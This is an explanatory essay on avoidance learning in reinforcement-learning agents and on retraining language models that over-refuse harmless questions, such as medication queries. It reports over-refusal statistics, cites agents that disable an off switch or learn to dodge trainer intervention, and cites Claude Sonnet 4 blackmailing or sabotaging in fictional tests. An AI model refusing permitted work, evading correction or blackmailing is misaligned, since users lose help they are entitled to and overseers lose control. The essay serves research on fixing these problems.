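Both explanations could be true at once. An agent that keeps walking down the corridor and collecting the reward must be learning something about the corridor. The important question is whether it would make the same choice if it also valued the safe route accurately. In the lava world it should, because the valuable goal gives more than six times as much reward. The choice is closer in the shock-tile world, where both routes lead to the same goal. Prasad's agents discounted future reward by 1% per step, so a detour of ten extra steps would lower the value of the goal by only about 10%, and even a small outdated penalty on the detour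 could determine which route the agent takes.

The treated agents chose the lava corridor 93% of the time, compared with only 53% for agents of the same design that had never been penalised. An outdated penalty on the safe goal would produce this difference. But some of the unpenalised agents may have settled on the safe goal early and never explored further, and penalising that goal would have stopped them from settling there too.

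The training schedule gives another reason for doubt. Prasad lists a learning rate that falls steadily during training for all the agents. If it fell over the same period as the charge, both would have reached a tenth of their starting values at the same time, and the agents would have learned least from the safe route when the charge for taking it was nearly gone.

None of Prasad's measurements distinguishes between the two explanations. The paper reports which route the agents chose but not the critic's estimates for the two routes, and Prasad did not train the treated agents further. One good test would be to place a treated agent on the safe route and compare the critic's estimate with the reward the agent collects there. Another would be to make the safe goal more valuable than the other and see whether treated agents switch to it as quickly as agents that never incurred the charge.

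### Avoidance in other simulations

Prasad reproduced the simulated depression and addiction in a three-dimensional world, where agents saw images instead of a symbolic grid, but could not reproduce the anxiety condition. The agents always took the safe route even without a penalty, so the penalty could not make them more avoidant and there was nothing to treat. The evidence that forced exposure works on simulated agents therefore comes from two small grid worlds.

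Avoidance itself is easier to find in other studies. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes agents with an adjustable threshold for fear. When the threshold was too low, they never approached the feared states and found the goal less often. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes a route-planning agent on a grid that took long detours around places with a bad history, even when it could see the whole map and a safe direct route existed. Seeing the map did not help because the penalty that caused the detours came from the agent's memory. Susie, by contrast, could correct her belief by looking into the coffee shop, because what she saw there was relevant to what she feared.

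### How learners credit an action they did not choose

Under Prasad's penalty, the agent still chose its own actions and learned from them on-policy. If a trainer instead forces the agent to take the action it avoids, the learning method determines which action gets credit for the result.

A value learner updates its estimate for the action it took, whoever picked that action. The update rule in the worked example works this way, and so does Q-learning, its standard extension to sequences of actions. Q-learning moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward plus the value of the best action available next.

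*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four learning methods when something overrides the agent's choices. Two are versions of Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates using a particular next action instead of the best one. In one test, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random.

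| Method | What it learns from | Disabled the switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The executed action, then the best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The executed action, then the next action its own policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The executed action, then the next action that really happens | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of a whole policy | Yes | No |

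Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa update the value of the action that was executed, but estimate future reward as if the trainer will not override the agent again. This suits forced exposure, because the agent corrects its estimate without learning to escape the trainer. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies take future overrides into account. If the forced actions reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid situations in which the trainer intervenes.

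Evolution strategies have a further weakness under forced exposure. They try many slightly different policies and keep the ones that get the most reward. If the trainer forces the avoided route every time, all policies get the same reward for that choice, whichever route they would have taken, so the method cannot select for policies that choose the avoided route.

Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, which makes it a counterexample to earlier researchers' view that on-policy methods adapt to overrides and off-policy methods ignore them. Langlois and Everitt also show that the value learners arrive at correct estimates only if every action keeps occurring in every situation. Occasional random choices may not ensure this when a supervisor can override them.

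### The policy-gradient learner

Policy-gradient learners, including PPO agents, store a preference score for each action instead of an estimate of its value. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two routes, the probability of taking the feared one is

p = e^F / (e^F + e^S)

where F and S are the scores for the feared and the safe route. In the simplest version, after a trip along the feared route that brings reward r, F rises by

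a × w × (1 − p) × r

and S falls by the same amount. Here a is the learning rate and w is a weight, which is 1 if the learner chose the route itself. If the trainer chose it, the standard correction sets w to the learner's own probability of choosing the route divided by the trainer's. This is called importance weighting. It makes the updates match, on average, what the learner would have learned from its own choices.

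Suppose the learner takes the feared route with probability 0.001, so the scores are about 6.9 apart. The feared route is now worth 1 and the safe route 0. The learning rate is 0.1, and the trainer forces the feared route every time, so the weight is 0.001/1.

| | Change in each score on the first forced trip | Forced trips until the learner would choose the feared route half the time |
|---|---|---|
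| With the correction | 0.0001 | About 5,100 |
| Without the correction | 0.1 | 40 |

The correction cancels the benefit of forcing. A thousand forced trips have about as much effect as the single trip the learner would have made on its own in a thousand trials. Without the correction, the first update is 1,000 times larger. This difference shrinks as the learner becomes more likely to make the trip on its own, so the totals differ by a factor of about 130, not 1,000.

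But the uncorrected update is biased. Suppose the safe route is worth 2 and the feared route 1, and the trainer forces each half the time. With the correction, the learner keeps preferring the safe route, but without it the learner drifts towards taking the feared route on a third of its trips, in proportion to the two rewards. Subtracting the learner's average reward from each result, as actor-critic methods do, fixes the problem in this example. With more than two actions, uncorrected forcing can still push the learner for a while towards whichever action the trainer forces most.

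A simple recording error can also make exposure strengthen the avoidance. If the program records the route the learner chose instead of the one it was forced to take, a good result on the avoided route raises the score for the safe one.

### Slow even with full information

On the expectancy account, a rat keeps running because it lacks evidence about staying. A policy-gradient learner can be slow even when it has the evidence. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the standard update for a learner that sees after every round what each action would have paid:

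new score = old score + a × p × (payoff of the action − average payoff)

Because of the factor p, the score of an action that the learner almost never takes barely changes, however large the reward would have been. In the two-route example, a learner that is shown both rewards every round still needs about 5,100 rounds.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrated this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of rounds, then tails. The learner adapted slowly after the switch. When the researchers added a third action that always lost, the learner's losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. A simple method without the factor p kept these losses constant.

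Their remedy is to remove the factor, which cuts the 5,100 rounds in the two-route example to about 70. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues explain in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2022) that this makes the updates erratic when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. The learner then has to divide each payoff by the probability of the action, so an action with a probability of 0.001 has its payoff multiplied by 1,000 on the rare occasions when it occurs. Morrill and colleagues propose a compromise between the two rules.

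Forced exposure might avoid this trade-off. If the trainer makes the learner take the feared route on half of its trips, the learner can divide by 0.5 instead of 0.001, and it would learn quickly without the wild swings. This follows from the formula but would need testing in larger networks.

Learning can still be slow after the factor is removed. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) compares learning rules in a game of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs change every 3,000 rounds. Rules of the kind Hennes and colleagues build on also slowed considerably after a change, while a different rule adjusted quickly.

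A long history of penalties makes matters worse. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, considered a learner with one situation and two actions whose values swap after n updates. They proved that standard policy-gradient learning needs at least n further updates to undo the old preference. An alternative rule, which pushes the scores towards whichever action currently has the highest estimated value, needs at most

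2 + (1/a) × ln(1 + 2an)

updates. With a learning rate of 0.1, the alternative can undo 1,000 updates in 55 and 10,000 in 78. The rule has drawbacks, including that an update can sometimes make the policy worse, which a modified version avoids.

The rats in the platform task also needed longer treatment after longer training, but the resemblance may be superficial. A policy-gradient learner can strengthen its preference while it avoids successfully, which the simple update rule does not allow, so it would behave somewhat like an animal with a habit. The alternative rule assumes the learner already has the right values, so an avoidant agent would still need exposure to correct its critic.

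### Ways of forcing exposure

Researchers have developed several methods, mostly for other purposes, that could bring an agent into contact with what it avoids. The methods differ in how much they force that contact.

| Method | What it makes the learner do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the avoidance response | Take the feared action while the mask is on | The preference for avoiding survives |
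| Masking, but updating as if there were no mask | Take the feared action and credit it in full | Large, unstable changes in behavior |
| Starting in the avoided situation | Find out what happens there | The learner never practises going in |
| Handing control to an exploring policy | Learn from another policy's visits | The exploring policy meets real dangers too |
| A bonus for neglected actions | Choose the feared action now and then | Endless retesting of real dangers |
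| A fading charge on avoidance | Choose the feared action itself | An outdated charge, or escape to a third option |

Action masking is the closest equivalent of a closed door. The program replaces a forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, so the action's probability is practically zero. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show that training also leaves the action's original score unchanged. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) makes the same point about factory scheduling, where training lowers the scores of permitted actions that turn out badly but does not change the scores of forbidden ones.

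Masking can therefore fail completely for an avoidant agent with two routes. With the safe route masked, the feared route has a probability of 1, so the factor (1 − p) in the update is zero and neither score changes. The critic may learn that the feared route is now safe, but the actor goes back to avoiding it as soon as the mask is removed. If the actor and critic share part of a network, as they did in Prasad's agents, some of what the critic learns may carry over to the actor.

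Huang and Ontañón also tested the effect of removing a mask. Their agents gathered resources in a simple strategy game, and the mask stopped them from selecting invalid units. The agents scored 40 on maps of every size with the mask, but the same agents scored 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest without it. The result shows how a learner can come to depend on a restriction, although the masked actions were useless moves rather than avoidance responses.

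They also tried a "naive" version, which picks actions with the mask on but updates the scores as if there were no mask. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) points out that the policy choosing the actions then differs from the one the update assumes. Naive masking is the same as forcing an action without the correction, so it would teach an avoidant actor to take the feared route. Agents trained this way reached high scores, but their behavior changed abruptly between updates. On the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents with ordinary masking.

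Permanent masks also stop the learner from learning about the masked action. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, proposes making the restriction depend on how the agent reached a square. For example, a rule against moving right twice in a row still lets the agent try moving right from every square, as long as it sometimes arrives from another direction. Blocking avoidance on some visits and allowing it on others would likewise keep both estimates up to date. Chen's method for checking whether a rule is harmless in this sense works only in a fully known and predictable world.

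The trainer can start episodes in the avoided situation without blocking anything, as experimenters do when they put a rat into the dark compartment. Ordinary policy-gradient learning updates each situation in proportion to how often the agent visits it, so the agent hardly improves in situations it avoids. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, proved that the agent is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the updates for every situation add up without limit. Starting some episodes in every situation is one way to meet this condition, but few environments allow it.

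But an agent that starts in the middle of the lava corridor does not take the step into it, so its score for that step stays the same even as it learns how to cross the corridor and what lies at the end. To change that score, the trainer would also have to start some episodes at the entrance and force the first step.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes avoid the need for special starting points by training two policies. "Dr Jekyll" always acts to get as much reward as possible, and "Mr Hyde" only explores. One policy controls each whole episode, and Jekyll learns from the experience of both. In small simulated worlds, this method recovered from a poor policy better than competing methods did. But Hyde is not trained to avoid harming the agent, so the method suits simulations better than places where mistakes do damage.

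Optimistic estimates make an agent explore without being forced. Setting all of a neural network's initial estimates high works only briefly. Rashid and colleagues found that training on familiar cases also changes the estimates for unfamiliar ones, in ways that are hard to predict. They use a bonus for rarely tried actions, but it does little for an action that has been tried and punished many times.

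A bonus based on time does not have this problem. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton gave one agent a bonus that grew with the square root of the time since it had last tried an action. That agent and two without the bonus learned a long path through a maze. After 3,000 steps, Sutton opened a shortcut and left the long path open. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. The others had no bonus for exploring and already had a path that worked, like Prasad's agents on the detour.

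The worse the agent expects an action to be, the less often the bonus makes it try that action. In the worked example, staying looked 9 points worse than crossing, and a bonus equal to the square root of the number of trials would outweigh this after 81 trials. For the rat that starts from −50, the gap is 49 points and the wait is 2,401 trials. The bonus also keeps sending the agent back indefinitely, even if the danger remains. Before the shortcut opened, Sutton's agent earned slightly less than it could have, and he notes that it would do worse than an agent without the bonus in a world that never changes.

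When avoidance is penalised, the agent itself chooses the feared action, so its updates need no correction for forcing, but the size of the penalty is hard to get right. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties for invalid moves in place of masks. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 per invalid move led to a score of 40, the same as with ordinary masking, and a penalty of 1 led to a score of 0. The heavily penalised agents made no invalid moves, but they gathered no resources either. Too large a penalty on avoidance could similarly teach an agent to avoid more than the safe route. After phasing out the penalty, the trainer could also force the agent to take the safe route a few times, so that it learns the route is no longer penalised.

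## Forced exposure in the training of language models

Developers train language models partly by having graders score their answers. Suppose a user asks a model whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with paracetamol. Early in training, the graders marked down every answer to a medication question, so the model learned to reply that it cannot give medical advice. The graders now approve of careful answers, which give the usual guidance and say who should check with a pharmacist first. But the model still refuses, so it seldom produces a careful answer for them to approve.

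Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in 2022, suggests how the effect of such a penalty could last. It is the hypothesis that in people, and possibly in AI, each reward strengthens whatever led the learner to act as it did. Over time this builds up many separate influences on the learner's decisions ("shards"), each active in situations like those that formed it. On this view, the old penalties would leave a shard against answering that becomes active whenever the model receives a medication question. If that shard always prevails, the model never gives the answers that could weaken it. The theory is speculative, but simulated agents with much simpler learning rules also get stuck, so the practical problem does not depend on it.

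*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing a query that sounds harmful but is benign. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), several prominent models released in 2023 refused harmless questions because of single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Linux process. These refusals have become less prominent, but some models still refuse many medical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On two of the five, the refusals clustered in basic science, including receptor pharmacology. The cause is unknown, but if a separate filter produced these refusals, retraining the model would not remove them.

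### How the parts correspond

| Part | Rat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Feared situation | The tone sounds in the box | A user asks about medication |
| Avoidance response | Running to the other side | Refusing to answer |
| Aversive outcome | A shock | A low score |
| What has changed | The shock is off | Graders approve of careful answers |
| Blocking | A closed door | Training on an answer the model would not have chosen |

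The model cannot leave the equivalent of the feared situation, because the trainers choose the questions. It avoids the penalty by not answering, which is passive avoidance. Penalising its usual refusal may not be enough, because the model can change the subject or reply vaguely instead. The trainers have to supply a careful answer, or wait for the model to produce one and reward it.

How long a model would take to correct itself without forcing depends on how rare its careful answers have become. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose a model that refuses nearly all medication questions writes eight answers to each and gives a careful one once in 1,000 attempts. Then 99.2% of the groups contain only refusals. If all refusals get the same score,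 none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from those groups. But 10,000 questions would still yield about 80 careful answers, each scoring far above its group's average, so a long run might correct the model without any forcing. If the model gave a careful answer only once in a million attempts, the same run would have about an 8% chance of producing even one.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, observed that when models over-refuse, words that would begin a real answer remain among the candidates for the next word but are not selected. This suggests that the probability of answering is often small but not negligible. Still, *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) questions whether current reinforcement learning makes language models explore enough, and argues for deliberately rewarding exploration.

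### What the penalty leaves behind

In the worked example, blocked trials corrected a stored estimate of the penalty. Many language models store no such estimate. GRPO uses the group's average score in place of a critic. PPO trains a critic, but developers normally discard it when training ends. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, never estimates a penalty. The lasting effect of these methods is to change how likely the model is to give particular responses.

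Telling a model that the penalty for wrong answers has changed may not help much. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes models that solved logic puzzles and could answer "I don't know". Models trained with a higher penalty answered fewer puzzles than those trained with a low one, keeping to cases where they judged their answers more reliable. The researchers also trained one model with varying penalties and stated the penalty in the prompt. Changing the stated penalty affected this model's behavior much less than training separate models with different penalties did.

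An explicit penalty estimate may persist outside the language model. Developers often train a second network, called a reward model or preference model, to predict the graders' scores, and then use its predictions to train the language model. If the reward model learned from the old grades, it will keep penalising careful answers, so forcing the language model to answer would be like blocking an animal's escape while the shock is still on.

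Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas. They found that selecting training examples by a preference model's score worked worse than checking directly whether Claude had behaved well (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). They think the preference model's scores were a poor measure of appropriate behavior in such situations. Trainers of the medication model should therefore first check how the reward model scores some careful answers.

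Trainers also have options that animal experimenters lack. They can have new graders score answers that earlier graders penalised years ago, without the model producing any new answers. They can also return to a copy of the model from before the penalty and repeat the later training with the new grades. Returning to the earlier copy may be better, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that already-trained models can be much harder to change and that starting from a base model is often best.

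There is no evidence that a model feels fear when it refuses. Residual fear therefore has no known counterpart in a language model, although trainers can measure a remaining tendency to refuse. Exposure and response prevention also depends on the patient's consent, and training involves nothing comparable.

### Ways of getting the avoided answer into training

The main candidates differ in where the careful answers come from and what the training does with them.

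| Procedure | Data that enter | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | Careful answers from people or another model | Makes every word of the examples more likely |
| Demonstrations in reinforcement learning | Outside answers mixed with the model's own | Favors whichever answers score above the group's average |
| Rescored old data | Stored answers with new grades | Favors old answers that now score well |
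| A cost on the default response | The model's own answers | Makes refusing less likely, whatever replaces it |

Supervised training is the most direct form of forced exposure. It makes its largest updates on words the model would rarely have chosen, much like forcing an action without correcting for its low probability, so it can change a confident refusal quickly. But the model learns whatever the examples contain. If every medication question in them is answered, the model may learn to answer all such questions, including those it should refuse.

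### Choosing the supervised examples

The right examples depend on how the refusal arose, and graders may never have penalised the answer in question. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models on toxic requests paired with safe refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest more than 75%. But the models also rejected over 20% of harmless requests that sounded toxic. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusal reached about 10% even for ordinary requests. A model might therefore refuse the ibuprofen question because it learned to refuse questions about overdoses.

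*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies this spread. The researchers used another language model to extract "refusal triggers" from harmful requests, and found that the more closely a harmless request resembled these triggers, the more often models rejected it. They then trained models on harmless examples chosen to match the triggers, instead of on general harmless text. Over-refusal fell substantially, and the models kept strong defences against attempts to make them misbehave. By the same logic, the medication model would need training on harmless questions that resemble the ones it learned to refuse, since examples of cooking advice would do little.

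The researchers detected refusals mainly by keywords, a crude measure that cannot show whether an answer was useful or handled a borderline case well. A model that replaced "I can't help with that" with empty generalities might count as improved.

The training can also change less of the model. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, identified the internal activity that triggers refusals and fine-tuned a single layer to adjust it. This reduced over-refusal on several benchmarks, and the models could still handle harmful queries.

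It seems possible, then, to reduce excessive refusals without giving up many warranted ones, and a comparison across models supports this. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on paired harmful and harmless instructions. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models' over-refusal rates did not correlate with how often they carried out harmful instructions. This shows that a model can be safe without refusing indiscriminately, but it does not show that retraining a particular model will preserve its warranted refusals.

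### Demonstrations mixed into reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also use outside answers, scoring them rather than simply copying them. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) adds solutions from a stronger model to the group of answers that GRPO compares. Suppose seven of the medication model's answers are refusals scoring 0.2, and the eighth is a careful answer from a pharmacist scoring 1. The average is 0.3, so the pharmacist's answer is 0.7 above it and each refusal is 0.1 below, and the model can learn from these differences. If four of the model's seven answers are later careful ones that also score 1, the average rises to 0.7 and the pharmacist's answer is only 0.3 above it, so the outside answer has less influence as the model improves.

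The size of the update is still a problem. The method assumes the outside author was certain of every word, so the usual correction weights each word by the model's own probability of choosing it. The model is unlikely to choose the opening words of a careful answer, so they would get a very small update, like the forced actions of the simulated agents. A second component of the method is intended to keep the model exploring throughout training.

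*Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixes an expert's choices with the model's own, word by word, mostly where the model is uncertain. This preserves variety in reasoning tasks but seems badly suited to treating avoidance. A model that begins a refusal with 99.9% probability is nearly certain of that choice, so it would get little guidance at the point where it most needs it.

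A method that responds to failure would fit better. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model makes its own attempt, and if this fails some criterion, the trainers give written feedback to an expert version of the model. They then train the original to match the expert version's probabilities for each word. For the medication model, the feedback might be that general guidance on common painkillers is acceptable. The company Cursor used a version of this technique for its Composer 2.5 model.

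All three methods aim to make models better at solving problems or following feedback, so they bear on refusals only by analogy.

### Rescoring old answers

If the medication model now refuses nearly everything, its recent outputs contain little worth rescoring. Trainers would need answers from before the penalty made it refuse. Suppose they have kept 1,000 of these, all of which the old graders marked down. New graders might approve 700 and reject 300 for giving wrong or dangerous advice. The trainers could then pair each approved answer with a refusal to the same question and train the model to prefer the answer. For the 300 rejected answers, they could still train the model to prefer refusing, or write a better answer.

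This procedure is the least forceful because the model does not have to produce anything risky. It also separates mistaken penalties from sound ones answer by answer. Its weakness is that the old answers come from an earlier version of the model, so their wording and mistakes may differ from what the current model would write.

No study seems to have directly tested rescoring on over-refusal. The closest experiment is in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), which gave malicious examples different weights during safety training and lengthened the example refusals to include the information needed to justify them. The paper reports a better balance between safety and over-refusal, with a small effect on general abilities. The experiment changed how much each example counted but did not check whether the original grade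 was right, as rescoring would.

### A cost on the default response

Trainers can also penalize avoidance and leave the model to find an alternative. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAGE* with a model that rewrites search queries. The model tended to copy the user's query unchanged, because the original already worked well and even sensible rewrites often scored lower. So the researchers changed the prompt to encourage rewriting and subtracted a small fixed amount from the reward for every exact copy. The search score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the relevant documents rank among the first ten results.

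| Training condition | Queries changed | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says to keep the query if no better one is found | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt encourages rewriting | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Prompt encourages rewriting, and copying costs 0.02 | 99.8% | 0.692 |

Most of the improvement came from the new prompt. Adding the penalty nearly eliminated copying, but the search score fell by 0.002. Wang and colleagues suggest that some queries were already as good as they could be, so changing them made them worse. A difference that small could also be chance. The experiment did not test the penalty with the old prompt, so it cannot show the penalty's effect alone.

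The default in this experiment was copying, and a bad rewrite only makes a search worse. A penalty for refusing, however, would push the medication model towards answering everything, including questions where a wrong answer could kill someone. Trainers could limit the penalty to questions that pharmacists have already judged safe to answer. They could also phase it out, as Prasad did for the grid-world agents, so that it doesn't permanently bias the model against refusing.

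The model may also find a third option. Adding a comma to a search query would avoid a penalty for copying it, and a vague reply about seeing a professional might avoid a penalty for explicit refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines refusals in conversations about mental health, also counts replies that redirect the user to another topic as refusals. Trainers would need a similarly broad definition of the behavior they penalize.

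### Exploring the danger in reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can consider a danger without acting on it. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that several open models seldom explored a harmful reading of a request in their reasoning, and that when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar think both tendencies contribute to over-refusal, because a model that cannot safely examine a harmful reading has trouble telling when a request is harmless.

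They trained a small model with two opposing rewards on harmful requests, one for exploring the harmful reading in its reasoning and the other for ending with a safe answer. On harmless requests, they rewarded helpfulness. They then combined safety on harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones into a single score from 0 to 1:

| Training | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 0.892 |
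| Both rewards, added together and applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
| Each reward applied to its own part of the response | 0.930 |

Kim and Kumar report that training on the sum of the rewards was unstable. In one version, the model's reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on ordinary requests, and its answers to those requests became less helpful. Exposure can therefore backfire if the training credits the wrong part of a response.

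The combined score is a quadratic mean, so uneven scores rate slightly higher than even ones with the same average. A model with 1.00 for safety and 0.84 for willingness to answer scores 0.923, while one with 0.92 on both scores 0.920. A higher combined score can therefore hide a drop in either measure, and trainers who want to protect warranted refusals should look at both. The method also resembles the therapy in which patients imagine a feared disaster, but unlike the therapy, it may expose anyone who can read the model's reasoning to harmful text.

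### Whether the change carries over

A medication model that gives careful answers in a chat may still refuse when it works as an agent in a pharmacy's records system, much as many rats in the platform task resumed avoidance after the barrier was removed. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues provide evidence about whether training transfers between settings, although they taught models to refrain from misconduct rather than to do something they avoid.

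Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail someone or sabotage research to achieve a goal. The untreated model misbehaved 22% of the time.

| Training examples | Size in tokens (pieces of text) | Misbehavior in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
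| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behavior alone made little difference, even though they closely resembled the test, while adding the reasons for the behavior helped much more. The advice examples were the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave an opinion, but they matched the best result with a small fraction of the text. Their effect depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Misbehavior was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

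Training on similar dilemmas and training on advice worked equally well on the test dilemmas. In separate, broader audits, however, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name. Behavior in the dilemmas improved faster when chat training included descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions.

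Some gains also survived later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents remained after reinforcement learning. However, this later training targeted harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. It is less clear whether a new willingness to answer medication questions would survive training that mostly rewards caution.

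Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about different specifications for their behavior, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models could end up with different values. Similarly, fifty careful answers about ibuprofen might teach one model to weigh the risks of each question and another that warnings about medicine no longer matter. Explaining why the graders approve of some answers and reject others should make the first lesson more likely.

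These successes have not solved the general problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A model's written reasons for answering may therefore not reliably show whether its old tendency to refuse has gone. Trainers would have to test the medication model in settings that differ from its training, and possibly examine its internal activity.

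### Telling an outdated penalty from a sound one

All of these procedures assume that the penalty is wrong, but a model should refuse some medication questions. *Aletheia* (2026) describes an offline system that helps clinicians in poorly equipped settings make diagnoses. If a clinician asked its small language model what dose of the antibiotic gentamicin to give a three-kilogram newborn, the model would ordinarily answer, and a wrong dose is the most harmful output the system could produce. Forcing the model to answer dosing questions would remove a penalty it needs.

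Whether a refusal is sound depends on how often the model would be right and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −L. If the model is right with probability p, answering is better than refusing when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a mistake is 9 times as bad as a correct answer is good, the model should answer only if it is right more than 90% of the time. If a mistake is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%. A model that is right 95% of the time should answer in the first case and refuse in the second.

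A penalty can therefore become outdated in two ways: graders may decide they overrated the harm of a mistake, or the model may have become more accurate. Trainers can check both before changing the penalty. They can ask pharmacists to grade a sample of the old penalised answers without seeing the original scores, and they can measure the current model's accuracy on each kind of question, since a high average could hide frequent errors about newborns. If neither the harm nor the accuracy has changed, the penalty is probably as sound as before.

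The graders' judgment also needs checking. *Beyond the Single Turn*, which draws on users and mental health professionals, recommends using clinical expertise in the design of refusals, because a badly handled refusal can add to someone's distress or discourage them from seeking care. A refusal may also rest on a rule that the request doesn't mention, as when a pharmacy agent declines a harmless-looking request for a patient's records because it lacks authorization. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counts a refusal as justified if a policy or an approval requirement called for it. It checks policies and permissions directly where it can, and uses a language model to judge only the remaining cases.

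Models can also refuse too little. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models on medical questions with altered evidence. In a random sample of 1,600 answers, a language-model judge found no refusals, even though some of the questions were potentially hazardous. A developer who has read only about over-refusal might force exposure on a model that already answers too readily.

Developers can enforce a refusal outside the model when it needs to be reliable. Aletheia screens the clinician's text with ordinary code before the model receives it, and declines requests for drug doses and prescriptions. Retraining or replacing the model does not change this screen. The screen made no errors on 21 test questions, too few to show that it would be reliable in use. A similar screen would let trainers encourage the medication model to answer questions about ibuprofen with less risk of giving users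 doses for newborns. They would still need to test the model with the screen switched off, because a working screen would hide the loss of any warranted refusals during training.
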